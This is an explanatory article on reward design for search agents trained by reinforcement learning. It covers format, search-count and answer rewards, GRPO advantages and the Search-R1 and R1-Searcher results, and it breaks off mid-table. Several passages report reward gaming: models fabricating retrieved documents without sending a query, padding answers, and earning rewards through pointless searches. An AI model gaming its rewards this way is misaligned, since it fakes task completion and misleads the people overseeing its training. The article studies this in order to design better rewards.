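# Format rewards and retrieval quality in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

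## How a search agent is trained and scored

A search agent is a language model that writes queries for a search engine, reads the documents that come back, and repeats this until it gives an answer. The older method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), runs a single search on the user's question and adds the results to the model's prompt. A single search often isn't enough when a question links several facts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second query may have to name a person or place that only the first result reveals. A search agent can read that result before writing the second query.

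Early search agents relied on hand-written prompts or on imitation of good example transcripts, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Many developers now use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Which behaviour scores highly depends on what the program checks. It may check that the output is well formed, that the model made a search, or that the final answer is right, but often it does not check the quality of the documents retrieved.

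### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, consisting of the reasoning, the queries, the returned documents and the answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belong to?" To answer it, the agent has to identify the king, Naratheinkha, then his father, Narathu, and then Narathu's dynasty, the Pagan.

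A language model produces one continuous stream of text, so the surrounding software needs a way to distinguish queries from reasoning. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses four pairs of opening and closing tags for this.

| Name of the tag | Who supplies the text inside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| think | the model | Naratheinkha reigned from 1171 to 1174, so the next step is to find his father |
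| search | the model | Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty |
| information | the search engine | passages titled Narathu, Naratheinkha and Saw Lu |
| answer | the model | Pagan dynasty |

The model writes until it closes a search tag. The software pauses it, sends the query to the search engine, and inserts the results between information tags. The model then continues with all the preceding text in its context. The loop ends when the model closes an answer tag or reaches its action limit. If the model writes neither a usable query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink.

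Huang and colleagues recorded the query in the table as the first search of one rollout, though their agent wraps its queries in a different tag, native to the underlying model. The search returned the three passages listed. One identifies Naratheinkha by the dates of his reign, and another places Narathu in the Pagan dynasty. The search did not return a passage establishing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

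A careful agent would now search for Naratheinkha's father, read the result and answer. A hastier one could guess the family link from the first three passages and answer at once. A third could overlook the father and give the son's dynasty, which was also the Pagan. All three would answer correctly, so a score based only on the answer would be the same for each.

### From scores to updates

The most common training method in this literature is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, often five. A program scores each one, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group. The result of that comparison is the rollout's advantage:

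$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of five rollouts on the Burma question are correct and earn 1, and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +2. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation biases the method by giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

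When all five rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the group. Jayadas and colleagues stress that this applies to five failures as well as five successes. One of the failed rollouts may have found most of the evidence, but if the reward covers only the answer, it scores the same as the others.

The advantage then enters the quantity that training tries to maximise. In the form that Jin and colleagues use for search agents, it is

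$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t I_{i,t}}\sum_{t:\,I_{i,t}=1}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

The index $t$ runs over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model writes a token now, divided by that probability when it produced the rollout. Raising $J$ means raising this ratio in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it in rollouts with a negative one. Once the ratio has moved by more than $\epsilon$, set at 0.2, the clip prevents further movement in the same direction from increasing $J$. The last term penalises drift from a frozen reference copy of the model.

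In plain GRPO, every token that the model wrote in a rollout has the same advantage $A_i$, whether it belongs to a useful query, a useless one or the final answer. If an agent wastes its second search and still answers correctly, training strengthens the wasted search along with the rest. Deciding which actions in a rollout a reward should strengthen or weaken is called credit assignment, and plain GRPO does not attempt this within a rollout. It relies on averages over many questions, since useful queries should appear more often in successful rollouts.

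In loss masking, the symbol $I_{i,t}$ equals 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that the search engine supplied. The returned documents are part of the rollout, so without the mask, training would push the model towards reproducing encyclopaedia text. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways, and it averaged 43.1% correct over seven test sets with the mask and 34.3% without it. The mask excludes good and bad documents alike, so they influence the update only through what the model writes after reading them and through whatever the reward measures.

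The main alternative to GRPO is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It replaces the group average with a second network trained to estimate the expected reward, and this requires considerably more memory.

### Scoring answers and scoring documents

Three measures recur, both as rewards during training and as test scores afterwards. They can disagree about the same rollout.

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. If the only reference answer is "Pagan dynasty", then "pagan dynasty." scores 1 and "Pagan" scores 0.

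Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "Pagan dynasty", the answer "Pagan" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Wrong answers can also earn credit: "Konbaung dynasty", the name of a much later Burmese dynasty, scores 0.5 because it shares the word "dynasty" with the reference.

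Retrieval recall measures what the agent retrieved, but papers define it in two ways. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of the needed evidence that the agent retrieved, judged against documents that annotators marked as supporting the answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts a success whenever the answer string appears anywhere in the retrieved text. After the first query of the Burma rollout, recall is two thirds by the first definition, because the link between father and son is missing, and 1 by the second, because the passage on Narathu mentions the Pagan dynasty. The second definition needs no annotation, but the answer string can also appear in a passage unrelated to the question.

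### The Search-R1 recipe

Most experiments in this field start from Search-R1 or are compared with it. Zhao and colleagues call it the most widely adopted baseline of its kind, and Jayadas and colleagues call it the reference recipe. Its agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using a retriever called E5, which turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the three passages closest to the query. The agent gets at most four actions per question. It is trained on questions from the training sets of two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and is rewarded only for an exact match on the final answer. Jin and colleagues used PPO by default and tried GRPO as a variant.

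The corpus and the retriever stay fixed during training, so the agent can get better documents only by writing better queries or more of them. No query helps when the corpus lacks the needed document. Zhao and colleagues checked the 2018 corpus against the annotated evidence for three popular datasets and found 295,331 supporting documents missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they had sampled, 3,321 depended on evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

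Search agents are usually tested on seven question sets. Three consist mostly of questions about a single fact. The other four are "multi-hop", meaning that the answer depends on a chain or combination of facts, so the agent will usually need several searches. The table gives the exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues report for models with 7 billion parameters, and the number of linked facts that Jayadas and colleagues list for each set.

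| Test set | Facts to link | Trained to reason, no search (%) | RAG, one search (%) | Search-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| PopQA | 1 | 20.2 | 39.2 | 45.7 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| Bamboogle | 2 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 43.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2–4 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2–4 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 19.6 |

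Search-R1 scores highest on every set, so a reward for correct answers can produce an agent that benefits from a search engine. It is harder to tell how much of the gain over RAG comes from better searching, because Search-R1 was trained on these questions and the RAG model was not. The model without search answered more than half of TriviaQA correctly from memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a good search, at least on questions about well-known things.

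Comparisons between papers need care because few groups use the recipe unchanged. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use token F1 as the reward and search a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, while Jayadas and colleagues train only on MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues argue that the field has no common standard for training search agents, and that differences in tools, rewards and settings make results from separate papers hard to compare. Experiments that change one part of the recipe and hold the rest fixed give stronger evidence.

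### The question in dispute

Jin and colleagues listed as an open problem whether rewarding only the answer would be enough to teach an agent to search meaningfully and consistently, and they took their results as a sign that it is. Wang and colleagues call this assumption questionable because the feedback is sparse and arrives only at the end, and the agent may never learn which of its searches was at fault.

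A developer can score more of the rollout than the final answer by adding a format reward for correct tags, a search-count reward for searching at all, a retrieval reward for the content of the documents, or an evidence-use reward for what the model does with them. Each added reward gives the agent another opportunity for reward gaming, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage. For example, an agent rewarded for each search can search more, regardless of what the searches return. The dispute is therefore over what a training program should score besides the final answer.

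## What a format check sees and what it cannot teach

The clearest case of an agent rewarded for form alone comes from Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*. They trained language models to search in two stages, and in the first stage neither the answer nor the retrieved documents affected the score. A rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search and another 0.5 for correct format:

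$$R_{\text{stage 1}} = 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[n\ge 1] + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{correct format}]$$

Here $n$ is the number of searches, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues call the first term a retrieval reward, but it depends only on $n$, not on what the searches return.

To be correctly formatted, an output had to put the reasoning, the queries and a short final answer in their own tags and contain no garbled text. Only the search engine could supply the documents. Song and colleagues tightened these rules as they found models getting around them. Some models had opened a documents tag without sending any query and written the "documents" themselves.

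This stage was meant to teach the model that it could call a search engine, and how. A model that never calls one cannot discover that searching leads to better answers. When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model stopped retrieving and answered directly, though they give no accuracy figures for that run. The first stage used only 350 questions, compared with 8,148 in the second.

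The second stage removed the reward for searching. The reward became the token F1 of the answer, minus 2 if the format was wrong. Since F1 never exceeds 1, even a perfect answer scores −1 if its tags are broken, while a completely wrong answer with correct tags scores 0. The reward still did not score the retrieved documents directly, but a better query could now raise it by leading to a better answer.

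The two stages together produced a capable agent, at least on familiar kinds of question. A judge model marked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version correct on 75.0% of HotpotQA and 65.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two datasets that supplied its training questions. The strongest earlier system in the comparison, ReARTeR running on GPT-4o-mini, scored 50.6% and 53.4%. The two systems were nearly equal on the datasets that supplied no training questions. Both scored 54.4% on Bamboogle, and on MuSiQue the Qwen version scored 31.4% and ReARTeR 30.2%.

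Most of the paper's ablations concern the second stage, and the choice of answer reward had the largest effect. The model trained on F1 averaged 60.6% over three test sets, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference. The model rewarded for containing the reference scored 59.5%, but it often padded its answers. The model trained on exact match scored only 39.7%. It nearly matched the others on HotpotQA but scored far lower on the other two sets. Search-R1 learned to search from exact match alone, and Song and colleagues' exact-match version also scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, so the low scores may have more to do with this set-up than with exact match.

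Including training questions that an untrained model rarely got right led to more searches and raised the average from 58.8% to 60.8%. Training on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone produced higher rewards during training than HotpotQA alone did, but a lower test average (43.6% against 54.6%). None of these runs isolates the first stage's effect on query quality.

The format reward probably did very little. A format checker is a short program, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, prints its checker in full. The program first counts the opening and closing tags of each kind and rejects the rollout if the numbers differ. It then checks their order: reasoning comes first, followed either by a search, its results and more reasoning, or by the answer. A rollout fails if a tag is out of order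 or if there is any text between the tagged sections. The program does not check the text inside a pair of tags.

A search for "banana" therefore passes the format check on the Burma question. An empty search tag also passes, as does a rollout with no search, because the format allows reasoning followed directly by an answer. R1-Searcher's separate reward term for making a search rules out rollouts with no search, but not irrelevant queries like "banana".

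### Why the expected update to the query is zero

The format reward itself does not push the model to search better, even as a by-product of practice. A short derivation shows why.

Let $f$ be what the check tests, which is whether the tags are in order and, in R1-Searcher's case, whether the agent searched at all. Let $c$ be the content, above all the wording of the queries. The model produces $f$ and $c$ together with probability $p(f)\,p(c\mid f)$, and the reward $R(f)$ does not depend on $c$.

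The starting point is the policy-gradient formula, which the machine-learning lecture notes from Stanford derive. It states that the expected update is the average, over rollouts, of the reward times $\nabla\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of what the model wrote and $\nabla\log p$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that text more likely. The log-probability splits into $\log p(f)+\log p(c\mid f)$. The second part, which concerns the choice of content once the format is given, contributes

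$$\sum_f p(f)\,R(f)\sum_c p(c\mid f)\,\nabla\log p(c\mid f)=\sum_f p(f)\,R(f)\,\nabla\sum_c p(c\mid f)=\sum_f p(f)\,R(f)\,\nabla 1=0$$

The first equality holds because $p\,\nabla\log p$ is $\nabla p$. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible contents sum to one for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its teaching site on reinforcement learning, uses the same step to prove that a reward received before an action adds nothing, on average, to that action's update. CampusAI's *Annex 5* uses it to show that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged.

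Suppose a well-formed rollout contains a useful query 30% of the time and a useless one 70% of the time, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the useful query, controls the choice. A rollout with the useful query pushes the parameter up by 0.7 times its reward, and a rollout with the useless query pushes it down by 0.3 times its reward. If both earn 1, the average push is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The pushes cancel because the useless query's push is smaller but occurs proportionally more often. If only the useful query earned the reward, the average push would be +0.21.

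GRPO uses the advantage in place of the reward, but this does not help train the query. If every reward in a group depends only on format, so do the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantage therefore also depends only on format, and the sum is still zero.

The result concerns the average update. In a single batch, useless queries may happen to appear in the better-formatted rollouts, and training will then strengthen them. The next batch may have the opposite effect. The content of queries can therefore drift under a format reward, but the reward does not push it towards better searches.

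### How the queries can change anyway

The same parameters produce the tags and the queries, so an update that makes the tags more reliable will also change the queries somewhat. It might even improve them, if tidy formatting and sensible searching happen to be correlated in the model. But that improvement would come from luck or the model's earlier training, since the format reward would be the same if the queries got worse.

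Content can also affect the format. A strange query or overlong reasoning can make the rollout more likely to reach its length limit before the answer tag. Training then discourages such content, but only because of its effect on the format. In the notation above, this effect enters through $p(f)$.

This indirect pressure could discourage careful searching. Suppose an agent formats each search correctly 95% of the time. A rollout with one search passes the check 95% of the time, but one with three searches passes only about 86% of the time. The Burma question needs three linked facts, yet R1-Searcher's first stage gives no extra reward for a second or third search. An agent that struggled to format its tags would maximize its reward by searching once, with any query, and then answering.

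The derivation also describes the plain policy gradient, while GRPO adds length normalization and clipping, which affect some texts more than others. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so when the advantage is positive, it reinforces each token in a short rollout more strongly than each token in a long one. Clipping, with its limit of 20%, affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), this asymmetry can amplify responses that were already likely, even when the reward carries no information.

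Experiments with random rewards suggest that such side effects can be large. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards did not carry over to two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, and largely disappeared on a newer exam.

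Researchers disagree about what caused these gains. One explanation is that clipping strengthened the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. A third group finds the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and attributes the gains to the strength of the model. These experiments involved mathematics and no searching, but they suggest that a rise in accuracy after training on format alone is weak evidence that the format reward taught a search agent anything about what to search for.

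### Five rollouts under three rewards

A group of five invented rollouts on the Burma question shows what each kind of reward can distinguish. The three pieces of evidence are the king, his father and the father's dynasty.

- Rollout A finds all three and answers "Pagan dynasty", which is right.
- Rollout B finds the first and third, as in the search that Huang and colleagues recorded, and gives a wrong answer.
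- Rollout C searches for Burmese recipes and gives a wrong answer.
- Rollout D searches for Burmese recipes and gives the right answer from memory.
- Rollout E breaks its tags, so no search takes place, and gives a wrong answer.

The table shows each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The mixed reward, which Jin and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter model, gives 1 for a right answer in good format, 0.4 for a wrong answer in good format, and 0 for a wrong answer in bad format. The last column adds 0.25 times the share of the evidence found. Huang and colleagues use the same weight with a different answer reward.

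| Rollout | Evidence found | Answer | Stage one of R1-Searcher | Mixed reward | Mixed reward plus evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | right | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+1.13) | 1.25 (+1.37) |
| B | 2 of 3 | wrong | 1 (+0.50) | 0.4 (−0.41) | 0.57 (−0.17) |
| C | none | wrong | 1 (+0.50) | 0.4 (−0.41) | 0.40 (−0.55) |
| D | none | right | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+1.13) | 1.00 (+0.81) |
| E | none | wrong | 0 (−2.00) | 0 (−1.44) | 0 (−1.46) |

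These advantages use the population standard deviation, which divides by five. Huang and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by four and shrinks every advantage by about 11% without changing their order.

Under the stage-one reward, training strengthens the search for recipes exactly as much as the search that found everything. The model learns from this group only to avoid what E did. This is useful, since E's broken tags prevented it from searching at all. But the model soon stops learning from this reward, because once all five rollouts are well formed and contain a search, they all earn 1 and every advantage is 0.

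The mixed reward also scores the answer, so it separates A from B, but it still ties A with D and B with C. On the first tie, *Search-G1* (2026) makes the general point that telling equally correct rollouts apart requires judging whether the model needed to search and whether its answer relied on what it found, and neither can be determined from correctness alone. The tie between B and C is a different kind of loss, because B was one fact away from a justified answer and training discourages its searches as strongly as it discourages the recipes.

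Suppose E now has correct tags but still gives a wrong answer. The mixed rewards become 1, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 0.4. After GRPO's rescaling, these give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the scores from a plain exact-match reward. The format reward cancels out in any group where every rollout is well formed. It can therefore speed up early training, but it has no direct effect once the model consistently uses the tags correctly.

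If all five answers were also wrong, every advantage would be zero. Lin and colleagues describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards questions on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place. This keeps each batch full of groups that the model can learn from, but it requires extra rollouts and discards partly successful searches along with the rest.

Adding the evidence term gives all five rollouts different scores, but the correction is modest. B's advantage is still negative, so training still makes its searches less likely, though by less than before. D's advantage is still strongly positive, so the recipe search becomes more likely. It is also unclear whether D should score below A. If the model can reliably answer without searching, D's fault was to search at all, and an evidence bonus would train the model to look up answers it can already give.

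### Four roles for a format term

Designers have built format checks into rewards in several ways, and the differences matter most when only the format or only the answer is right. The table compares a right answer in broken tags with a wrong answer in good tags, assuming the software ran a search in both cases.

| Role of format | Example | Right answer, broken tags | Wrong answer, good tags |
|---|---|---|---|
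| Whole reward, apart from the search count | R1-Searcher, stage one | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partial credit | Jin and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Penalty | R1-Searcher, stage two | −1 | 0 |
| Gate | Exact match that counts only in good format | 0 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues give partial credit, scoring a wrong but well-formed rollout at the format weight, $\lambda_f$, and a right but malformed one at $1-\lambda_f$. Format therefore matters more than the answer only when $\lambda_f$ exceeds 0.5. They tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and settled on 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for the smaller and larger ones. They report that the format term particularly helped base models, which have had little training in following instructions, but that a very large weight led the model to overfit to format.

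R1-Searcher's penalty is much harsher. Every well-formed rollout scores at least 0 and every malformed one at most −1, whatever their answers. If E in the example broke its tags under this rule, the five rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 1 and −2. Their mean is zero, so B and C would have zero advantage. The penalty on E would also widen the group's spread so much that the advantages of A and D would fall to +0.91, from the +1.22 they would get from exact match alone.

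A format gate adds no reward for good tags but withholds some other reward when the tags are bad. Gates often apply to a bonus and not to the main answer reward. Jin and colleagues, for instance, tested a bonus of 0.1 for wrong answers when the retrieved text contained the right one. They gave it only to well-formed rollouts, because their software could extract the retrieved text only from those. A gated reward can thus depend on the content of the documents, but the format check still depends only on the tags, so whatever the agent learns about searching comes from the gated reward.

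### Counting searches

The derivation also applies to a search-count reward. If $f$ includes the number of searches, the reward can teach the agent how many to make, and making more gives it more chances to find something. However, the expected update to the searches' wording, given their number, is still zero.

*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards an agent for each search after the first, to teach it to persist when a search fails. A rollout receives this retry reward only if it ends with a complete pair of answer tags, because otherwise the agent could keep collecting the reward without ever answering. The answer inside the tags does not have to be correct, and a second search would count even if it repeated the first word for word. The paper also defines a reward for varied queries, which would penalise such repetition, but does not use it in the experiment.

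In one experiment, two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were trained on documents about the Apollo 3 mission, one with the retry reward and one without. The best accuracy was 46.88% with the reward and 25.00% without it. The gap is large, but the evidence for it is thin because the evaluation set covered only 32 chunks of text. If each chunk supplied one question, the scores correspond to 15 and 8 correct answers. Neither model kept its gains. Accuracy fell to 0% by step 450 of 1,000 with the retry reward, and by step 700 without it. Both copies also earned a reward for retrieving exactly the right chunk, so the agent that learned to retry had a separate source of information about whether its searches were any good.

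The same device appears in agents that write long reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, reward the number of valid tool calls, $N$, up to six:

$$R_{\text{search}}=\min\left(\frac{N}{6},\,1\right)$$

Searching, opening a page and looking up academic papers all count equally. The cap is meant to avoid rewarding excessive searching, but six pointless calls earn the full amount. These calls account for up to a tenth of the total reward, and a format score accounts for up to another fifth. The format score is the sum of simple checks: 0.5 for answer tags, 0.2 for reasoning blocks, 0.2 for the presence of citations and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call. So an agent can collect 0.3 of a possible 1.0 regardless of what it finds or writes. Most of the remaining 0.7 comes from judge models that grade the report's content and citations, but up to 0.08 comes from fixed rules about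 the form, number and spacing of the citations.

The search term's weight of one tenth is probably too small to matter in most cases, but the term can become decisive when the other scores tie. This is because GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues use eight rollouts per question. If seven of them make six calls, one makes five, and all other scores are equal, the rewards differ by less than 0.02, but the advantages are about +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the eighth. Exact ties are unlikely here, because the judge grades an average of seven criteria per report on a five-point scale. They would be much more common with a binary right-or-wrong reward. Zhu and colleagues' main ablation keeps the mixture of rewards fixed, so it does not measure the search term's contribution.

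In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the MultiSearch agent can send several queries at once and earns a bonus of 0.1 if it averages more than two per step. It gets the bonus only if its answer has an F1 above zero, which means the answer shares at least one word with the reference. The bonus does not depend on whether the extra queries helped.

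The multi-query reward made a small measured difference in Liu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model. Average exact match over seven test sets fell from 41.6% to 40.4% when they removed a separate reward for summarising the results, and to 39.7% when they also removed the multi-query reward. The content of the queries seems to have mattered more. The full version's prompt includes suggestions for making the queries differ, such as rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. When they asked for several queries without this advice, the score was 37.8%, hardly better than the 37.4% of an agent that sent one query at a time and was rewarded only for its answer.

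MultiSearch is also one of the few papers to show the order in which an agent learns such things. Under GRPO, the multi-query reward rose quickly at the start of training, while the rewards for answers and summaries rose more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the multi-query reward dominated the combined signal because it was easy to earn. When they standardised each reward separately before adding them, the same model scored 41.6%, against 38.4% with GRPO. Their explanation may be incomplete, because separate standardisation also removes the effect of setting the multi-query bonus at only 0.1, which could make that reward more influential. But the early rise is what one would expect of a reward that an agent can earn without finding anything.

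Some designers also count searches in order to reduce them. In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, with a tenth of the reward for format and the rest for exact match. They reduced the score for a correct answer if the model had searched at all. Without this penalty, the agent soon used nearly all the searches it was allowed. With it, the agent used 67.1% of its allowance over five test sets and answered 54.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for the untrained model with two compulsory searches per question.

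The penalty can teach an agent to search less, but like a bonus, it does not depend on what the agent searches for. In the Burma group, A and D would lose the same share of their score, even though A found the evidence and D looked up recipes.

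## The case for relying on the answer reward

Good documents make a right answer more likely, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards the searches that find good documents. A search for Burmese recipes can earn as much format and search-count reward as a search for Naratheinkha's father, but it will lead to the right answer less often. With an answer reward, developers do not have to define a good document, label the evidence for each question or run a second model as a judge.

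According to *ARBOR* (2026), reinforcement learning for search agents relies almost exclusively on answer correctness together with a format penalty. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) describes an especially simple version used to train an agent called InfoSeeker. The reward is 1 if the format and the answer are both correct, and 0 otherwise. InfoSeeker, with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered 16.5% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. A Search-R1 model with 32 billion parameters correctly answered 3.9%. The reward does not fully explain this result, because supervised training had already taught InfoSeeker to attempt such tasks in the right format.

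A reward for good documents can also be gamed, because it needs a rule or judge to recognise them, and an agent can learn to satisfy that rule or judge without finding anything useful. For related reasons, Jin and colleagues avoided learned reward models when they designed Search-R1. Large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the specific form of a reward, and retraining such models adds cost. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a plain right-or-wrong score for physics problems, because a five-part reward gave wrong solutions credit for features of their typesetting. A lucky guess can still earn an answer reward, but then the user at least gets a right answer.

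### How strong the indirect signal is

Let $p_1$ be the chance of a right answer when the agent has found good evidence, and $p_0$ the chance when it has not. If the agent finds good evidence with probability $g$, its expected answer reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=g\,p_1+(1-g)\,p_0=p_0+g\,(p_1-p_0)$$

The average answer reward is therefore $p_1-p_0$ higher for good searching than for bad searching. In the earlier example, the agent wrote a useful query 30% of the time, and rewarding only useful queries gave an average push of +0.21 towards them. With an answer reward, the push becomes 0.21 × ($p_1-p_0$), where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the average rewards for the useful and useless queries. The format reward's push is zero because both queries receive the same reward.

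The table applies this to three situations with invented probabilities. The last column gives the share of five-rollout groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, assuming the rollouts are independent.

| Situation | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | $p_1-p_0$ | Average push | Groups with identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the evidence and can use it | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.158 | 20% |
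| The model already knows the answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | +0.004 | 72% |
| The model cannot make sense of the evidence | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.006 | 74% |

In the first situation, the answer reward gives a signal about three quarters as strong as a perfect reward for useful queries, and it needs no labels. In the other two, that signal almost disappears. GRPO learns nothing from most of the groups. In the rest, its rescaling produces large advantages, but they are only weakly related to whether the search was useful. When the model already knows the answer, about 30% of right answers follow a useful query, which is hardly more than the share of useful queries among all rollouts. When the model needs the evidence and can use it, 87% of right answers follow a useful query.

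The answer reward gives a weaker signal for early searches when a question has several links. Suppose the Burma agent has found everything except the family link, and its next search finds that link only 20% of the time. Its findings so far raise its chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. That is a gain of 0.15, compared with 0.75 if the next search always found the link. The gain will grow if the agent gets better at that last search, so the signal for early searches can stay weak until late in training.

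Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, came close to measuring $p_1$ and $p_0$. They ran six agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus with the same search engine. Human annotators had marked the documents from which a reader could derive each answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these documents and others retrieved none. Agents that retrieved at least one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that retrieved none, a gap of 0.716.

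This strongly supports the first step of the argument, at least on questions that models can rarely answer from memory. However, the comparison is between different agents on the same question, so the agents that found the evidence may also have been better at reading. Even these large, capable models often failed to use what they found. Between 36% and 52% of each agent's errors came after it had retrieved at least one of the marked documents.

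The follow-up study by Jin and colleagues tests more directly whether an answer reward changes how an agent searches. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several search engines, one of which returned random passages. Queries to that engine could find good evidence only by accident, and the agent soon stopped searching. It scored 24.1% on average, compared with 43.0% for the agent trained with E5. The agent trained with BM25, an older engine that matches keywords, gradually searched more and scored 35.2%.

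The formula predicts that the reward will neither encourage nor discourage searching when searches are useless, so searching probably had some small drawback, such as using up an action or filling the context with noise. Still, the agents learned different habits from the same reward, depending on how much searching could increase it. This is evidence that the answer reward affects whether and how often an agent searches, but weaker evidence about its effect on how well the agent words its queries.

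The value of a working search engine also varied between test sets. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known things, E5 raised the score by 28.0 points, from 17.7% with random passages to 45.7%. The gain on TriviaQA was only 14.4 points because the agent already answered 49.4% of the questions correctly with random passages. The gain on MuSiQue was 13.8 points because the agent answered only 19.6% of its multi-step questions correctly even with E5.

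### Adding a format reward

Jin and colleagues then tested what other rewards add to exact match. Their full reward, with a format weight $\lambda_f$ and a retrieval weight $\lambda_r$, is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{right answer, good format}\\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{right answer, bad format}\\ \lambda_f+\lambda_r & \text{wrong answer, good format, answer string retrieved}\\ \lambda_f & \text{wrong answer, good format, answer string not retrieved}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, bad format}\end{cases}$$

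For the format experiments, they set $\lambda_r$ to zero. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, on the Search-R1 training questions. Training lasted up to 600 steps, and if a run collapsed, they used the last checkpoint before the collapse. The table gives average exact match over the seven test sets, in percent.

| Model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format reward | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format reward |
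|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
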